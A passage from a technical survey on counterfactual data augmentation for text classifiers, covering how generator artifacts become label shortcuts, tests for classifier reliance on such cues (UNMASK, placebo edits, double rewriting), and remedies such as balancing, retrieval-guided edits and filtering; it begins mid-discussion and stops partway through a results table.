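A better design tests the classifier on edits from a different source than the edits it was trained on. Wang and colleagues did this for iFlip. They trained classifiers on original texts plus either iFlip's edits or human edits, then tested them on ordinary texts and on human edits. A phrase that only the generator uses cannot raise the score on human edits, but a habit that people and models share, such as negation, can.

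Swapping one language model for another has a similar limit, because models share many cues, as Proebsting and Poliak found for hypotheses written from scratch. Even a classifier that counted only its 50 most informative words did better than guessing on the other models' hypotheses.

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a fine-tuned classifier can tell with very high accuracy which model wrote a text, so changing the generator removes some regularities. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, identified the generator of passages about financial risk with 98.7% accuracy. This fell to 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after a style rewrite. Accuracy at telling generated passages from human ones stayed almost perfect throughout. Neither study used counterfactual edits, which keep much of the human original and should be harder to recognise.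 But if edits behave similarly, changing the generator or paraphrasing its output would remove the marks of one model and leave the provenance cue.

*Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (2025) infers whether a classifier was trained partly on generated text by comparing its confidence on generated and real texts with that of reference classifiers whose training data are known. A difference in confidence would show that the classifier had been exposed to generated text in training, but not that the style of such text pushes it towards a particular label.

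### An analogy from fake news detection

Fake news detection offers a direct test of that last step, though not with counterfactual pairs. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained detectors on real articles by people, fake articles by people and fake articles by ChatGPT. Their larger dataset, GossipCop++, has about 4,100 of each. Every machine-written article in the dataset was fake, so machine style predicted the label, just as traces of editing do when all the edits change the label in the same direction.

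Su and colleagues then had ChatGPT paraphrase real articles and tested the detectors on the paraphrases. The table shows percent accuracy on GossipCop++ for the large version of each model. The last column is for detectors also trained on paraphrased real articles.

| Detector | Real, by people | Fake, by people | Fake, by ChatGPT | Real, paraphrased by ChatGPT | Paraphrased, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
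| RoBERTa | 80.9 | 78.0 | 99.9 | 24.2 | 90.7 |
| BERT | 87.4 | 70.1 | 99.4 | 52.6 | 89.5 |
| ELECTRA | 80.2 | 71.7 | 99.9 | 32.0 | 90.8 |
| ALBERT | 93.0 | 56.4 | 98.5 | 58.0 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa | 92.6 | 67.6 | 99.9 | 38.4 | 94.1 |

RoBERTa correctly classified about four in five of the human-written real articles but only one in four of the paraphrases. Wrong labels are probably not the cause, because the researchers filtered the paraphrases by hand, and the paraphrases stayed very close in meaning to the originals (0.95 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1). The pattern is less informative on the smaller PolitiFact++, because RoBERTa misclassified about 70% of the human-written real articles there.

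Retraining also raised the ten detectors' accuracy on human-written fakes in GossipCop++ by 6 to 13 points, even though all the added articles were real. This fits the idea that the style cue had kept the detectors from learning other signs of falsehood. However, the before-and-after comparison leaves out ChatGPT's fakes, so the detectors could have improved on paraphrases partly by getting worse at detecting those fakes.

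Su and colleagues also ran the kind of retest that is missing for counterfactual pairs. They trained a logistic regression on measures of style and content, then removed the measures that differed between human-written and machine-written fakes. On GossipCop++, accuracy fell from 95.8% to 86.5% on machine-written fakes and rose from 47.3% to 53.9% on human-written fakes. Accuracy on real articles fell from 77.1% to 71.5%, so the removed measures had also carried some useful information.

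ChatGPT generated nearly every sentence of these fakes from a title and a short description. A minimal edit contains far less machine-written text, so the size of the effect does not carry over to counterfactual pairs.

### An analogy from image recognition

An analogy from images illustrates how balanced edits can bring back an old shortcut. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) describes a dataset in which most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. A developer adds synthetic pictures of the rare combinations until background and class are unrelated overall. Most synthetic pictures with water now show landbirds, while most real pictures with water still show waterbirds.

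Their Theorem 1 states that no choice of synthetic images avoids this. If B is the background, Y the class and G the source (real or synthetic), then every augmented version of a biased dataset has

P(Y | B, G) ≠ P(Y).

This is because adding synthetic pictures does not change the real ones, so when G is fixed at "real", the background predicts the class exactly as before. The same holds for the original texts in a counterfactual dataset. The theorem shows only that this information is present, not that classifiers use it.

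Qraitem and colleagues compared three ways of using synthetic images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on a dataset of dogs and birds, with the same number of synthetic images in each. The table gives the percent accuracy on the worst-performing combination of class and background, and the average over all combinations. Training on real images alone gave 30.6% on the worst combination and 68.1% on average.

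| Training method | Worst combination, real images | Average, real images | Worst combination, synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images fill the gaps in the real data | 59.5 | 75.6 | 68.7 |
| A balanced synthetic set joins the real data | 48.9 | 76.8 | 80.7 |
| Balanced synthetic set first, real data afterwards | 72.6 | 83.4 | 89.2 |

The last two rows use the same kind of synthetic data, but differ in whether the classifier trains on real and synthetic images together or in separate stages. Separating them raised the worst accuracy on real images by almost 24 points, which neither the amount of data nor badly labelled images can easily explain. Training in stages may help for reasons other than keeping the sources apart, though. When Qraitem and colleagues reversed the order and trained on real images first, the sources were still separate, but the worst accuracy was only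 59.6%.

In a two-dimensional map of the classifiers' internal representations, real and synthetic images formed separate clusters after mixed training but were closer together after training in stages. This is only indirect evidence that the classifiers used the source of an image to choose a class, since they could represent the source without using it. Heat maps of the regions that influenced single predictions are more direct evidence. For some synthetic dogs, the classifiers from mixed training relied on flaws in the generated picture, such as a paw with three toes, but the paper shows this for only a handful of images.

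## Testing whether a classifier relies on an editing cue

An audit may show that "simply" appears mostly in edits that end up negative, but a classifier trained on those edits may not have learned to use the word. A developer can check by changing the cue in a set of texts, without changing anything that determines the label, and measuring how much the classifier's predictions change.

### The basic test

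Deleting "simply" from "the ending is simply dull" leaves a review that is just as negative. If the deletion lowers the classifier's probability for "negative" from 95% to 85%, the classifier was relying partly on that word. Inserting "simply" into "the ending is moving" tests whether adding the word raises that probability. A developer repeats this for many texts and averages the change. Each text serves as its own control, so a paired t-test, which checks whether the average change differs from zero, can detect fairly small effects.

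Insertion has a practical advantage over removal because it works on unedited human-written reviews with either label. Removal needs texts that already contain the cue, and when the cue is a generator's stock phrase, most of those texts are the generator's edits. The negation stress test in the previous section is an insertion test, although the researchers compared accuracy rather than paired predictions.

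Probabilities can hide an effect when the classifier is already almost certain. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, therefore measure the change in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). In their model, a classifier that has learned the training data perfectly shifts its log-odds by a fixed amount when a cue appears, and that amount depends only on how common the cue is under each label. For a phrase found in 30% of negative and 10% of positive training texts, the shift towards "negative" is

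log(0.3/0.1) − log(0.7/0.9) ≈ 1.35.

A log-odds shift of 1.35 raises a probability of 50% to 79%, but a probability of 95% to only 98.7%. The calculation assumes that, among texts with the same label, the phrase is unrelated to the rest of the text. It still gives the developer a rough benchmark, since a measured shift near 1.35 would mean that the classifier gives the phrase about as much weight as its association with the label in the training data supports.

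The word "simply" may already have been associated with the negative label before augmentation. Running the same test on a second classifier, trained only on the original texts, shows how much the edits added to that association.

### From suspected features to tested ones

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate the whole process in *UNMASK*, from finding suspicious features to testing whether a classifier relies on them. They applied it mainly to BERT and RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI. Because crowd workers wrote MultiNLI's hypotheses, the results show how such a test behaves, but not how generated edits affect a classifier.

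In the first step of the pipeline, GPT-4o read 5,000 training pairs without their labels, in batches of 40, and proposed up to five surface patterns per batch. It wrote each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. The negation rule, for example, returns true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 words such as "never" or "don't". Each rule can be used to count a feature in the data and later to confirm that an edit has removed it. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checked the rules against examples and sent faulty ones back for repair. Of the 625 candidates, 172 remained after faulty rules were repaired and duplicates were merged.

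The researchers then tested each rule for an association with a label on 70% of the texts, much as in the audit described earlier, and kept it only if the association also held in the other 30%. They ranked the remaining rules and took the top ten.

They screened these ten features on counter-examples, which have the feature but a different correct label. For example, if the classifier predicts "contradiction" more often for counter-examples with a negation word than for texts without one, it may be relying on the word. All ten features passed for both models, so the screening ruled none out. It also can't show that a feature causes the predictions, because the counter-examples may resemble contradictions in other ways.

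For the decisive test, GPT-4o edited texts so that the rule became false but the label stayed the same. This is the reverse of writing a counterfactual pair, where the edit is meant to change the label and leave other features alone. Code checked that the feature was gone, and Qwen3-32B labelled the edited text without seeing the intended label. If either check failed, GPT-4o received feedback and tried again.

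Ravuru and Srivastava count a feature as exploited if removing it lowers the average probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points, with a paired t-test p-value below 0.01. The whole NLI run cost about $9.50 in model fees, mostly for writing the edits.

### What BERT and RoBERTa relied on

The next table lists the ten features. The odds ratio measures how strongly a feature is associated with its label in the held-out texts, where 1 means no association. The change is the average shift in BERT's probability for that label, in percentage points.

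| Feature | Label | Odds ratio | Change, BERT | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words exceed half of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.2 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.1 | −11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
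| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | −8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
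| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | No | No |

The three features that only BERT relied on show why the screening is not enough. RoBERTa predicted "contradiction" too often on the counter-examples for these features, but its predictions moved by less than three points when GPT-4o removed the features. A developer who used only the counter-examples would have concluded that RoBERTa relied on these features, which is wrong or at least poorly supported.

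The result in the last row is better read as undecided. Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as evidence that a model may not use a strong association in the data, but only 27 texts entered that test, and they put its chance of detecting an effect of the observed size at 34%. BERT's average shift of 7.4 points is close to the 7.9 for negation, which passed the test with 421 texts. The odds ratio is also unreliable, because the published shares imply that the rule was true for only about six held-out texts, five of them contradictions. A developer testing a rare phrase will also have too few texts, but can easily get more pairs by inserting the phrase with code.

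The removal edits also have weaknesses. One reviewer read 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label and 98 had properly removed the feature. Most of the label errors were subtle, such as "never" softened to "rarely". However, a rule checks only the words on its list. In the paper's worked example, the original hypothesis is that temples in Nepal may not take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o changes this to temples that "cannot" take the form because the style "is unknown". The negation rule misses "cannot", which is not among its 21 words, so the edit is accepted as free of negation when it isn't. If BERT responds to "cannot" as it does to "not", this edit understates how much BERT relies on negation.

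Other edits may overstate how much the classifier relies on a single feature. When a text contained several features, GPT-4o removed them together, and the researchers attributed the full change to each one. They therefore call the measured shift an upper bound on each feature's own contribution.

### Sentiment, toxicity and preference data

On sentiment, the pipeline found no exploited features. Its candidates for IMDb and SST-2 were lists of sentiment words, such as "stupid" and "terrible", with average odds ratios of about 5, but BERT's predictions moved by an average of only 0.7 points on IMDb and 0.3 on SST-2. BERT may still rely on sentiment words. To keep a review negative without "terrible", the generator has to leave or supply some other sign of a bad opinion, so the test measures only whether BERT depends on that particular word. A long review also usually contains more than one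 such sign. The test is better suited to a generator artifact such as "simply", which the developer can delete without replacing. The null result comes from a single training run of one model on human-written reviews.

Ravuru and Srivastava next used the confirmed features to retrain the classifiers. They grouped the training texts by label and by whether a feature was present, and drew equally from each group. The best retraining method also trained a small model on the features alone, so that the main model would learn more from what the features could not predict. On HANS, the dataset built to expose reliance on word overlap, this method raised BERT from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa from 74.5% to 78.6%, though BERT's results varied widely between runs. Using simpler lists of single words, found by counting, gave about 60.5% in a closely related comparison, so much of the gain did not require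 a language model to propose the features.

The methods ranked differently on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless. The score is accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, each combining one of two labels with one of eight identities, such as "Muslim" or "female". Retraining only the last layer worked best, raising accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. Earlier work had reached 70.1% with groups that people labelled by hand. On NLI, the same method reduced BERT's average shift under the removal test by 62%, but accuracy on the hardest MultiNLI group fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. A smaller shift after retraining is therefore not enough to show that a classifier has improved.

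In the toxicity data, removing the features lowered the probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 points. Removing derogatory words such as "idiot" caused the largest drop, but these words are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. As with "amazing" in a film review, testing the classifier cannot show whether a feature belongs to the task.

The researchers also ran the first two stages on RewardBench2, which pairs preferred and rejected chatbot answers. In the mathematics questions, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7 for the preferred answer. In the questions on staying focused, answers of more than 300 words tended to be rejected (odds ratio 6.4). In the safety questions, refusing a request about personal information had an odds ratio of 161 for the preferred answer, although refusing may be the right response. They tested no reward model on these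 features, so the figures apply only to the data.

### When the test edit changes more than the cue

A language model that writes test edits also leaves recurring patterns in the text, and these can distort the test just as they distort training data. *VoirDire* (2026), which studies language models used as judges, distinguishes two kinds of error in a rewrite: accidentally changing the content being judged, and changing something other than that content or the intended feature. UNMASK's second model checks for the first kind. The pipeline addresses the second only by instructing the generator not to introduce other features on its list.

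Any rewording can change many of a model's answers. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, 14.1% of the answers changed, and the difference between the two rates was well within chance. They also repeated an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical decisions, this time comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the words. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant.

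Random instability is less likely to produce an average shift in one direction than a changed answer, but rewording alone could still produce such a shift. UNMASK drew the texts for its removal test from training examples whose correct label was the one associated with the feature. A classifier tends to be confident about such texts, so almost any rewording could lower its probability for that label. This may account for some of BERT's shift of 7 to 15 points. A placebo edit, which rewords the same texts to a similar extent but leaves the feature in place, would show how much.

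*Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) uses this design for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. It masks the correct answer in one copy of a document and an unrelated passage of the same size in another. It then subtracts the effect of the second edit from that of the first, which removes any effect the two edits share. In a test of "simply", the placebo could be the deletion of an adverb that the generator does not overuse.

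Some cues can be tested without generating new text. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, noticed that human-written abstracts in several datasets kept the line breaks of their source files, while machine-written ones came as a single block. They used code to give machine-written abstracts the line breaks, double spaces and punctuation style of human ones, and to check that every letter and digit stayed the same. As a placebo, they applied the formatting typical of machine-written abstracts instead. On three sets of abstracts, the human formatting lowered one public detector's "machine" score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.20 to 0.27 more than the placebo did.

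One dataset provided an unusually good control because its formatting cue ran the other way, with line breaks only in the machine-written texts. The effect changed sign there, to −0.17, which generic sensitivity to edits would not explain. The method does not work for cues such as average word length, because no program can change average word length without changing the words.

### Rewriting twice

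Some cues, such as tone or complexity, can be edited only by a language model. For these, *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to cancel some of the unintended changes the generator tends to make. The method was developed for reward models, which score chatbot answers, but it applies to any classifier that returns a score.

The researchers describe GPT-4o's correction of typos more fully than its other habits. It nearly always fixed them, even when asked to change only one attribute. In training data, clean spelling would therefore become a cue that GPT-4o had edited the text. When the edited texts are used to test a classifier, the corrections mix the effect of spelling with the effect of the attribute.

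Let R(y) be the score of text y, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be rewrites that give the text the attribute or take it away. For a text that has the attribute, the two estimates of its effect are

single rewrite: R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

double rewrite: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

For a text with the attribute, the double-rewrite estimate replaces the original with a version in which the generator has removed the attribute and then added it back. For a text y without the attribute, the generator adds it and then removes it, and the estimate is R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)). Averaging the estimates over all the texts gives the overall effect.

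To test this, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did. One of these reviews began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", and a reward model scored it as follows.

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
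| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, wrongly suggesting that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. The double-rewrite estimate compares two corrected texts and gives zero. Over the whole dataset, as the researchers planted more typos, the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of the original reviews both became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

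A second experiment tested whether a sentiment classifier scored longer reviews as more positive. The researchers varied the mix of reviews until all the positive ones were long and all the negative ones were short. The plain comparison changed greatly with the mix. The single-rewrite estimate stayed small but drifted downwards, while the double-rewrite estimate did not change. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

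Theorem 4.1 in the paper gives sufficient conditions for the double-rewrite estimate to be right on average and to converge on the true effect as the sample grows. Besides random sampling and bounded scores, it assumes first that the unintended changes follow the same distribution whether the generator adds or removes the attribute, and second that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of everything else. Reber and colleagues don't claim that rewrites generally meet these conditions. The typo experiment comes close to meeting the first of these assumptions by design, since GPT-4o corrected spelling in both directions.

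The proof also assumes that each rewrite is a fresh draw from that distribution, so the rewriter's habitual changes must not accumulate over successive rewrites. If every pass adds eight words, the second rewrite is eight words longer than the first, and the difference does not cancel within a single text. The errors have opposite signs for texts with and without the attribute, so they cancel only in an average over equal numbers of both.

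### Errors that rewriting twice does not cancel

A direction cue breaks the first assumption because it is an unintended change that depends on the direction of the rewrite. In an example from the paper's appendix, GPT-4o had to give a neutral question about folding clothes a negative tone, and it inserted "annoyingly" and "frustratingly", words that would not belong in a positive rewrite. Reber and colleagues treat this as a case where sentiment is poorly defined and avoid such data. Matton and colleagues mention a similar problem, in which one version needs only a small, natural substitution and the other a longer or less fluent rewrite.

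The size of the error follows from the notation used earlier for editing habits, in a calculation that goes beyond the published theorem. Suppose a habit averages c + d in rewrites that add the attribute and c − d in rewrites that remove it, and does not occur in the originals. If each unit of the habit changes the score by β, and half of the originals have the attribute, the errors in the two estimates are

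single rewrite: βd

double rewrite: 2βd.

Rewriting twice removes the shared shift c for each text but doubles the error from d. If the attribute is sentiment and the generator adds "simply" to every negative rewrite and no positive one, c is 1/2 and d is −1/2. If the word lowers the classifier's probability for "positive" by 10 points, the double-rewrite estimate overstates the effect of sentiment by 10 points and the single-rewrite estimate by 5. The developer would conclude that the classifier responds well to sentiment, when part of that response is to "simply". A placebo paraphrase would not correct this either, unless it also added the word.

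The developer should therefore test the suspected cue itself, using code to insert or delete it where possible. If a language model has to make the change, the developer can also run the audit's counts of length, negation and common phrases on the test edits, separately for those that add the cue and those that remove it. Requiring an effect in both directions also helps. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts a feature as confirmed only if adding it raises a reward model's score and removing it lowers the score. In the paper's strongest results on one reward model, 65% of proposed features passed the first check, 59% passed the second, and 48% passed both.

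A provenance cue can violate the second assumption, that effects add up. Suppose again that a classifier treats "horror" as negative in original texts and as positive in edited ones. Both texts in a double-rewrite comparison have been through the generator, so the classifier may treat both as edited. The estimated effect of "horror" would then be positive, although the word lowers the score of an ordinary user's review.

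Testing "overall" by itself would not expose this classifier, because the word raises the score of some reviews and lowers that of others. The developer needs four versions of each human-written review, with "horror" or a neutral genre word, and with or without "overall". All four can be made by code. The quantity to measure, in log-odds, is

[R(horror, overall) − R(drama, overall)] − [R(horror) − R(drama)].

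If the classifier ignores signs of editing, the effect of "horror" is the same with and without "overall", and the average difference is close to zero. For the classifier just described, the average difference is positive if "overall" alone is enough to make a review look edited. A generator usually leaves several such signs, so inserting them together makes the test more sensitive.

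## Reducing the cue in generation and in training

A developer who finds a cue can change how the generator writes the edits or how the classifier trains on them. The choice depends on the fault, because a fix for one fault often doesn't fix another. For example, balancing the flip directions cancels the cue "overall" but doesn't remove the cue "simply".

### Provenance cues

The easiest remedy is to edit equal numbers of texts in each direction. This sets p to 1/2 in the covariance formula m[d + c(2p − 1)], so the term containing the shared shift c becomes zero. The formula assumes that the two labels are equally common overall, so the originals have to be balanced too. If a developer has 750 positive and 250 negative originals and edits 250 of each, half of the edits are positive but three quarters of the originals are. Texts with signs of editing are then still more likely to be negative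 than texts without them. The developer has to find more negative originals or drop 500 positive ones.

Even with balancing, a classifier can also learn to recognise edits, follow an old shortcut in the originals and reverse it in the edits. A more thorough remedy is to have the generator also reword each original while keeping its label, then train the classifier only on the two generated versions, one per label. Patterns common to all the generator's output then occur under both labels, even if every original had the same label. "Horror" also occurs equally often under both labels in the generated text, so recognising the generator's style no longer makes the old shortcut usable.

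Adding the reworded texts without removing the originals would leave the shortcut correlated with the label. If the shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of originals, it also agrees in 90% of the reworded texts and 10% of the flipped ones. With equal numbers of all three, it agrees in 63% of the data, compared with 50% if the originals are removed, and even a linear classifier would give it some weight.

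The two kinds of rewriting also have to resemble each other. A generator may change less when it rewords a text than when it reverses the opinion. If rewording shifts a habit by k and flipping shifts it by c, a difference of c − k remains. Instead of rewording, one can flip each edit back to its original label, as RATE does when testing a classifier. This should bring k closer to c with the same number of generator calls, but the text drifts further from what the reviewer wrote. Neither rewording nor flipping back removes a direction cue, and with both methods the classifier trains on no text written the way users write.

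A limited search found no published test of this remedy on counterfactual pairs. The nearest evidence comes from Su and colleagues, whose fake news detectors recognised paraphrased real articles much better once the training data included such paraphrases.

Plyler, Green and Chi (2021), in *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, instead trained the generators to avoid recognisable patterns. They used one generator per label, each a masked language model, which fills in blanked-out words. A second network, the discriminator, learned to distinguish the edits from real documents, while the generators learned to make this harder. The discriminator for positive text received only real positive documents and edits meant to be positive, which is the within-label comparison that works best in an audit. In principle, this penalises both provenance cues and direction cues.

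Training the generator against a discriminator requires access to the generator's weights, so it cannot be used with models available only through prompts. Such training also tends to collapse onto a few repeated outputs, which Plyler and colleagues prevented by weakening the discriminator. Real positive reviews rarely contain "horror", so the discriminator can penalise an edited review for keeping the word, even though both reviews in the pair should contain it. Plyler and colleagues limited this effect by copying all the text outside the edited passage.

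### Direction cues and borrowed wording

Asking the generator for variety is not enough to remove a direction cue. If ten stock phrases each appear in a different tenth of the negative edits and nowhere else, a classifier can use them to predict as many labels as it could from one phrase that appears in all of those edits. The classifier needs more data to learn ten phrases, but a generator can easily supply it. Variety helps more if the new wording also occurs in ordinary text at similar rates.

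*CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) therefore borrows wording from text that people wrote. For each film review, a retriever searches about 8 million sentences from Amazon, Yelp and IMDb reviews for similar ones that express the opposite opinion. The researchers trained the retriever on human edits as examples of good matches and paraphrases as examples of bad ones. A program reduces the retrieved sentences to a list of words, and GPT-3 edits the review using this list, the instructions from Kaushik's study and four worked examples. In one review, GPT-3 changed "affected" actors to "unaffected" ones when working without the retrieved words, and to "professional" ones when given them.

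The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a DeBERTa classifier. The first three columns are for sentiment, with 1,700 edits added to IMDb, and the last is for NLI, with 9,500 edits added to MultiNLI.

| Edits added | SST-2 | Twitter | Human edits of IMDb | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 75.3 | 83.8 | 68.2 |
| GPT-3 without retrieval | 88.4 | 75.9 | 86.2 | 64.4 |
| CORE | 90.8 | 78.1 | 86.4 | 72.6 |
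| Human | 88.2 | 75.8 | 88.5 | not tested |

GPT-3's own edits lowered accuracy on HANS, while CORE's raised it by more than four points. Retrieval made no difference on human edits of film reviews. The retriever also has to be good. Replacing it with an ordinary keyword search reduced accuracy on HANS to 60.5%, well below the result without any edits.

Retrieval reduced the share of NLI edits that used negation from 15% to 7%, but raised the share that only inserted words from 7% to 14%. GPT-3 alone contradicted "My taxes are $135" with "My taxes are not $135", whereas CORE, with retrieval, produced "My taxes are probably over $135". If many contradictions gain a "probably", that word could replace "not" as the cue. The percentages combine both flip directions, so it is unclear from them whether this happened.

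Two other results are only weak evidence against cues. Dixit and colleagues found that fewer words predict the label in CORE's edits than in human ones. However, when they manually checked a sample, 41% of the film review labels were wrong. A word that always fits the true sentiment would match the assigned label only 59% of the time, so wrong labels alone would weaken these associations. They also report a lower Self-BLEU score as a sign of diversity, but they computed it between each edit and its own original, so it measures how much the text changed. A generator that added the same phrase to every edit could still score well.

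### Why looser rewrites may trade one cue for another

*NeuroCounterfactuals* constrains the generator less. A program first picks out the content words of a sentence, such as "movie" and "plot devices", by linking them to ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts. GPT-2 then writes a new sentence that must contain those words, starting from either the original's first word or its longest neutral opening. To get the intended label, the method uses two versions of GPT-2, one fine-tuned only on positive sentences and the other only on negative ones.

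With 2,203 edits added in each case, rewrites from the neutral opening gave 91.9% accuracy on Amazon reviews, compared with 91.0% for Wang and Culotta's antonym swaps and 90.4% without edits. On human-edited film reviews, accuracy was 94.8% with the rewrites, 94.2% with the antonym swaps, 92.1% without edits and 96.1% with human edits.

A looser rewrite leaves more room for the generator's characteristic patterns to appear. Using a separate model for each label makes this worse, because any pattern that only one model produces is a direction cue. The next table compares sets of edits by distance (the number of changes), perplexity (lower means more predictable wording) and, in the last column, the share of two-word phrases that are distinct.

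| Source of edits | Distance | Perplexity | Distinct phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 19.3 | 0.49 |
| Antonym swaps | 13 | 65.6 | 0.58 |
| Rewrites from neutral opening | 48 | 12.7 | 0.45 |
| Rewrites from first word | 89 | 14.1 | 0.38 |
| Rewrites with no required words | 97 | 4.6 | 0.32 |

The generator repeated itself more when the rewriting was looser. Human edits scored higher on distinct phrases than edits from neutral openings, even though the human set is larger (about 8,500 sentences versus 4,700) and larger sets normally score lower. The paper warns that generated text may bring artifacts of its own. Only about half of the edits from neutral openings that the researchers checked had changed the sentiment.

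Among the loose rewrites, those closer to the original scored slightly higher, 89.3% against 88.4% on expert-written edits of IMDb reviews and 92.0% against 91.5% on Amazon. A developer who wants more variety can therefore loosen the edits moderately and should use the same model for both flip directions.

### Filtering by feature statistics

Another approach is to let the generator write freely and reject the examples that strengthen a cue. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, build up the accepted data in batches. Before each batch, they compute the audit's z-statistic for every feature in the data accepted so far and list the features most strongly associated with each label. They then reject any new example that has a feature listed for its label. The features include single words, two-word phrases,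 hypothesis length, word overlap and the prediction of a hypothesis-only classifier.

The filter rejected about 85% of the examples from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on SNLI. Wu and colleagues took this to confirm that the generator had picked up SNLI's cues, and they warn that adding its output unfiltered would strengthen those cues. To reduce rejections, they trained GPT-2 further to make the words that caused them less likely and the other words in rejected examples more likely. On one A100 graphics processor, training took about 24 hours per dataset and generation took another 35.

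The next table shows BERT's accuracy in percent. SNLI-hard leaves out the test pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right.

| Training data | SNLI | SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5 | 80.3 |
| Original plus filtered generated examples | 90.7 | 81.8 |
| Both parts filtered separately | 88.1 | 82.8 |

Filtering the human-written part as well gave the best result on the hard pairs but lowered the score on ordinary ones by more than two points. The new training sets were 1.7 to 2.1 times as large as the original, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data.

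GPT-2 wrote these examples from scratch, whereas a counterfactual edit is paired with an original. Rejecting the edit leaves the original without a partner, so words they share, such as "romantic", no longer appear equally often under both labels. The developer then has to drop the original too or request another edit. In the invented audit data, 300 of the 500 edits from positive to negative contained a negation. To cut that rate to the 20% found in genuine negative reviews, the developer would keep the 200 edits without a negation and only 50 of those with one. Keeping the directions balanced would then mean dropping 250 of the edits from negative to positive, leaving 500 of the 1,000 pairs.

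A filter also checks only the features in its list, so it can miss a cue such as the position of "overall". If the list includes all single words, the filter will reject "dull" and "moving" along with "simply", so a developer working on sentiment has to choose the features by hand.

### Edits in the wrong place

A generator told to reverse the opinion about a beer's smell may change the sentence about its taste. Plyler and colleagues analyse this fault for a system in which one network, the selector, picks the passage that decides the label, and a generator replaces it. Let x₁ be the text about smell, x₂ the text about taste and y the smell rating. If the selector picks the taste text with probability α, the link between each part and the label in the augmented data becomes

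P′(y | x₁) = (1 − α)P(y | x₁) + αP(y)

P′(y | x₂) = αP(y | x₂) + (1 − α)P(y).

With no errors, the smell text stays fully informative and the taste text contains no information for the classifier. Each error shifts some information from the smell text to the taste text. If both parts start out equally informative, augmentation helps only when α is below 1/2. If the taste text starts out less informative, α must be even lower, because there is less spurious information to remove and more useful information to lose.

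Plyler and Chi repeat the process, training a new selector on the augmented data and using it to edit the originals again, until the selector's choices stop changing. They prove in Theorem 1 that the error rate converges to what it would be if the spurious text carried no information about the label, provided that each selector has enough data and the first selector's error rate is below a threshold, α_T. Above the threshold, every round makes the selector worse, until it settles on the spurious text.

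In the paper's numerical example, the smell text agrees with the label 90% of the time and the taste text 85%, and the selector chooses whichever agrees more often in 35 observations. The first selector is wrong in 27% of cases. A normal approximation, which is not in the paper, gives an error of about 3% after one round and under 0.1% after two. It also puts the threshold at an error of about 55%, so a selector that started at 60% would get worse, reaching about 67% after one round.

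The paper also considers a less harmful mistake, in which the selector removes the taste sentence but the replacement is about smell. The result, "This beer smells great. It smells terrible", makes no sense, but it adds noise instead of teaching the classifier to rely on taste. A higher β, the probability that the new sentence is about the right aspect, lets the method tolerate more selection errors. However, the convergence analysis assumes β = 1 − α, which reduces the paper's formulas to the two above, so accounting for this kind of mistake does not strengthen the theorem.

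The experiments measured how often the selector chose a sentence that people had marked as relevant. For the last two datasets, which consist of reviews generated by Llama 2 7B, keywords replaced the human marks. The figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | No edits | One round | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 47.5 | 62.9 | 66.6 |
| Beer, smell | 56.0 | 77.8 | 93.6 |
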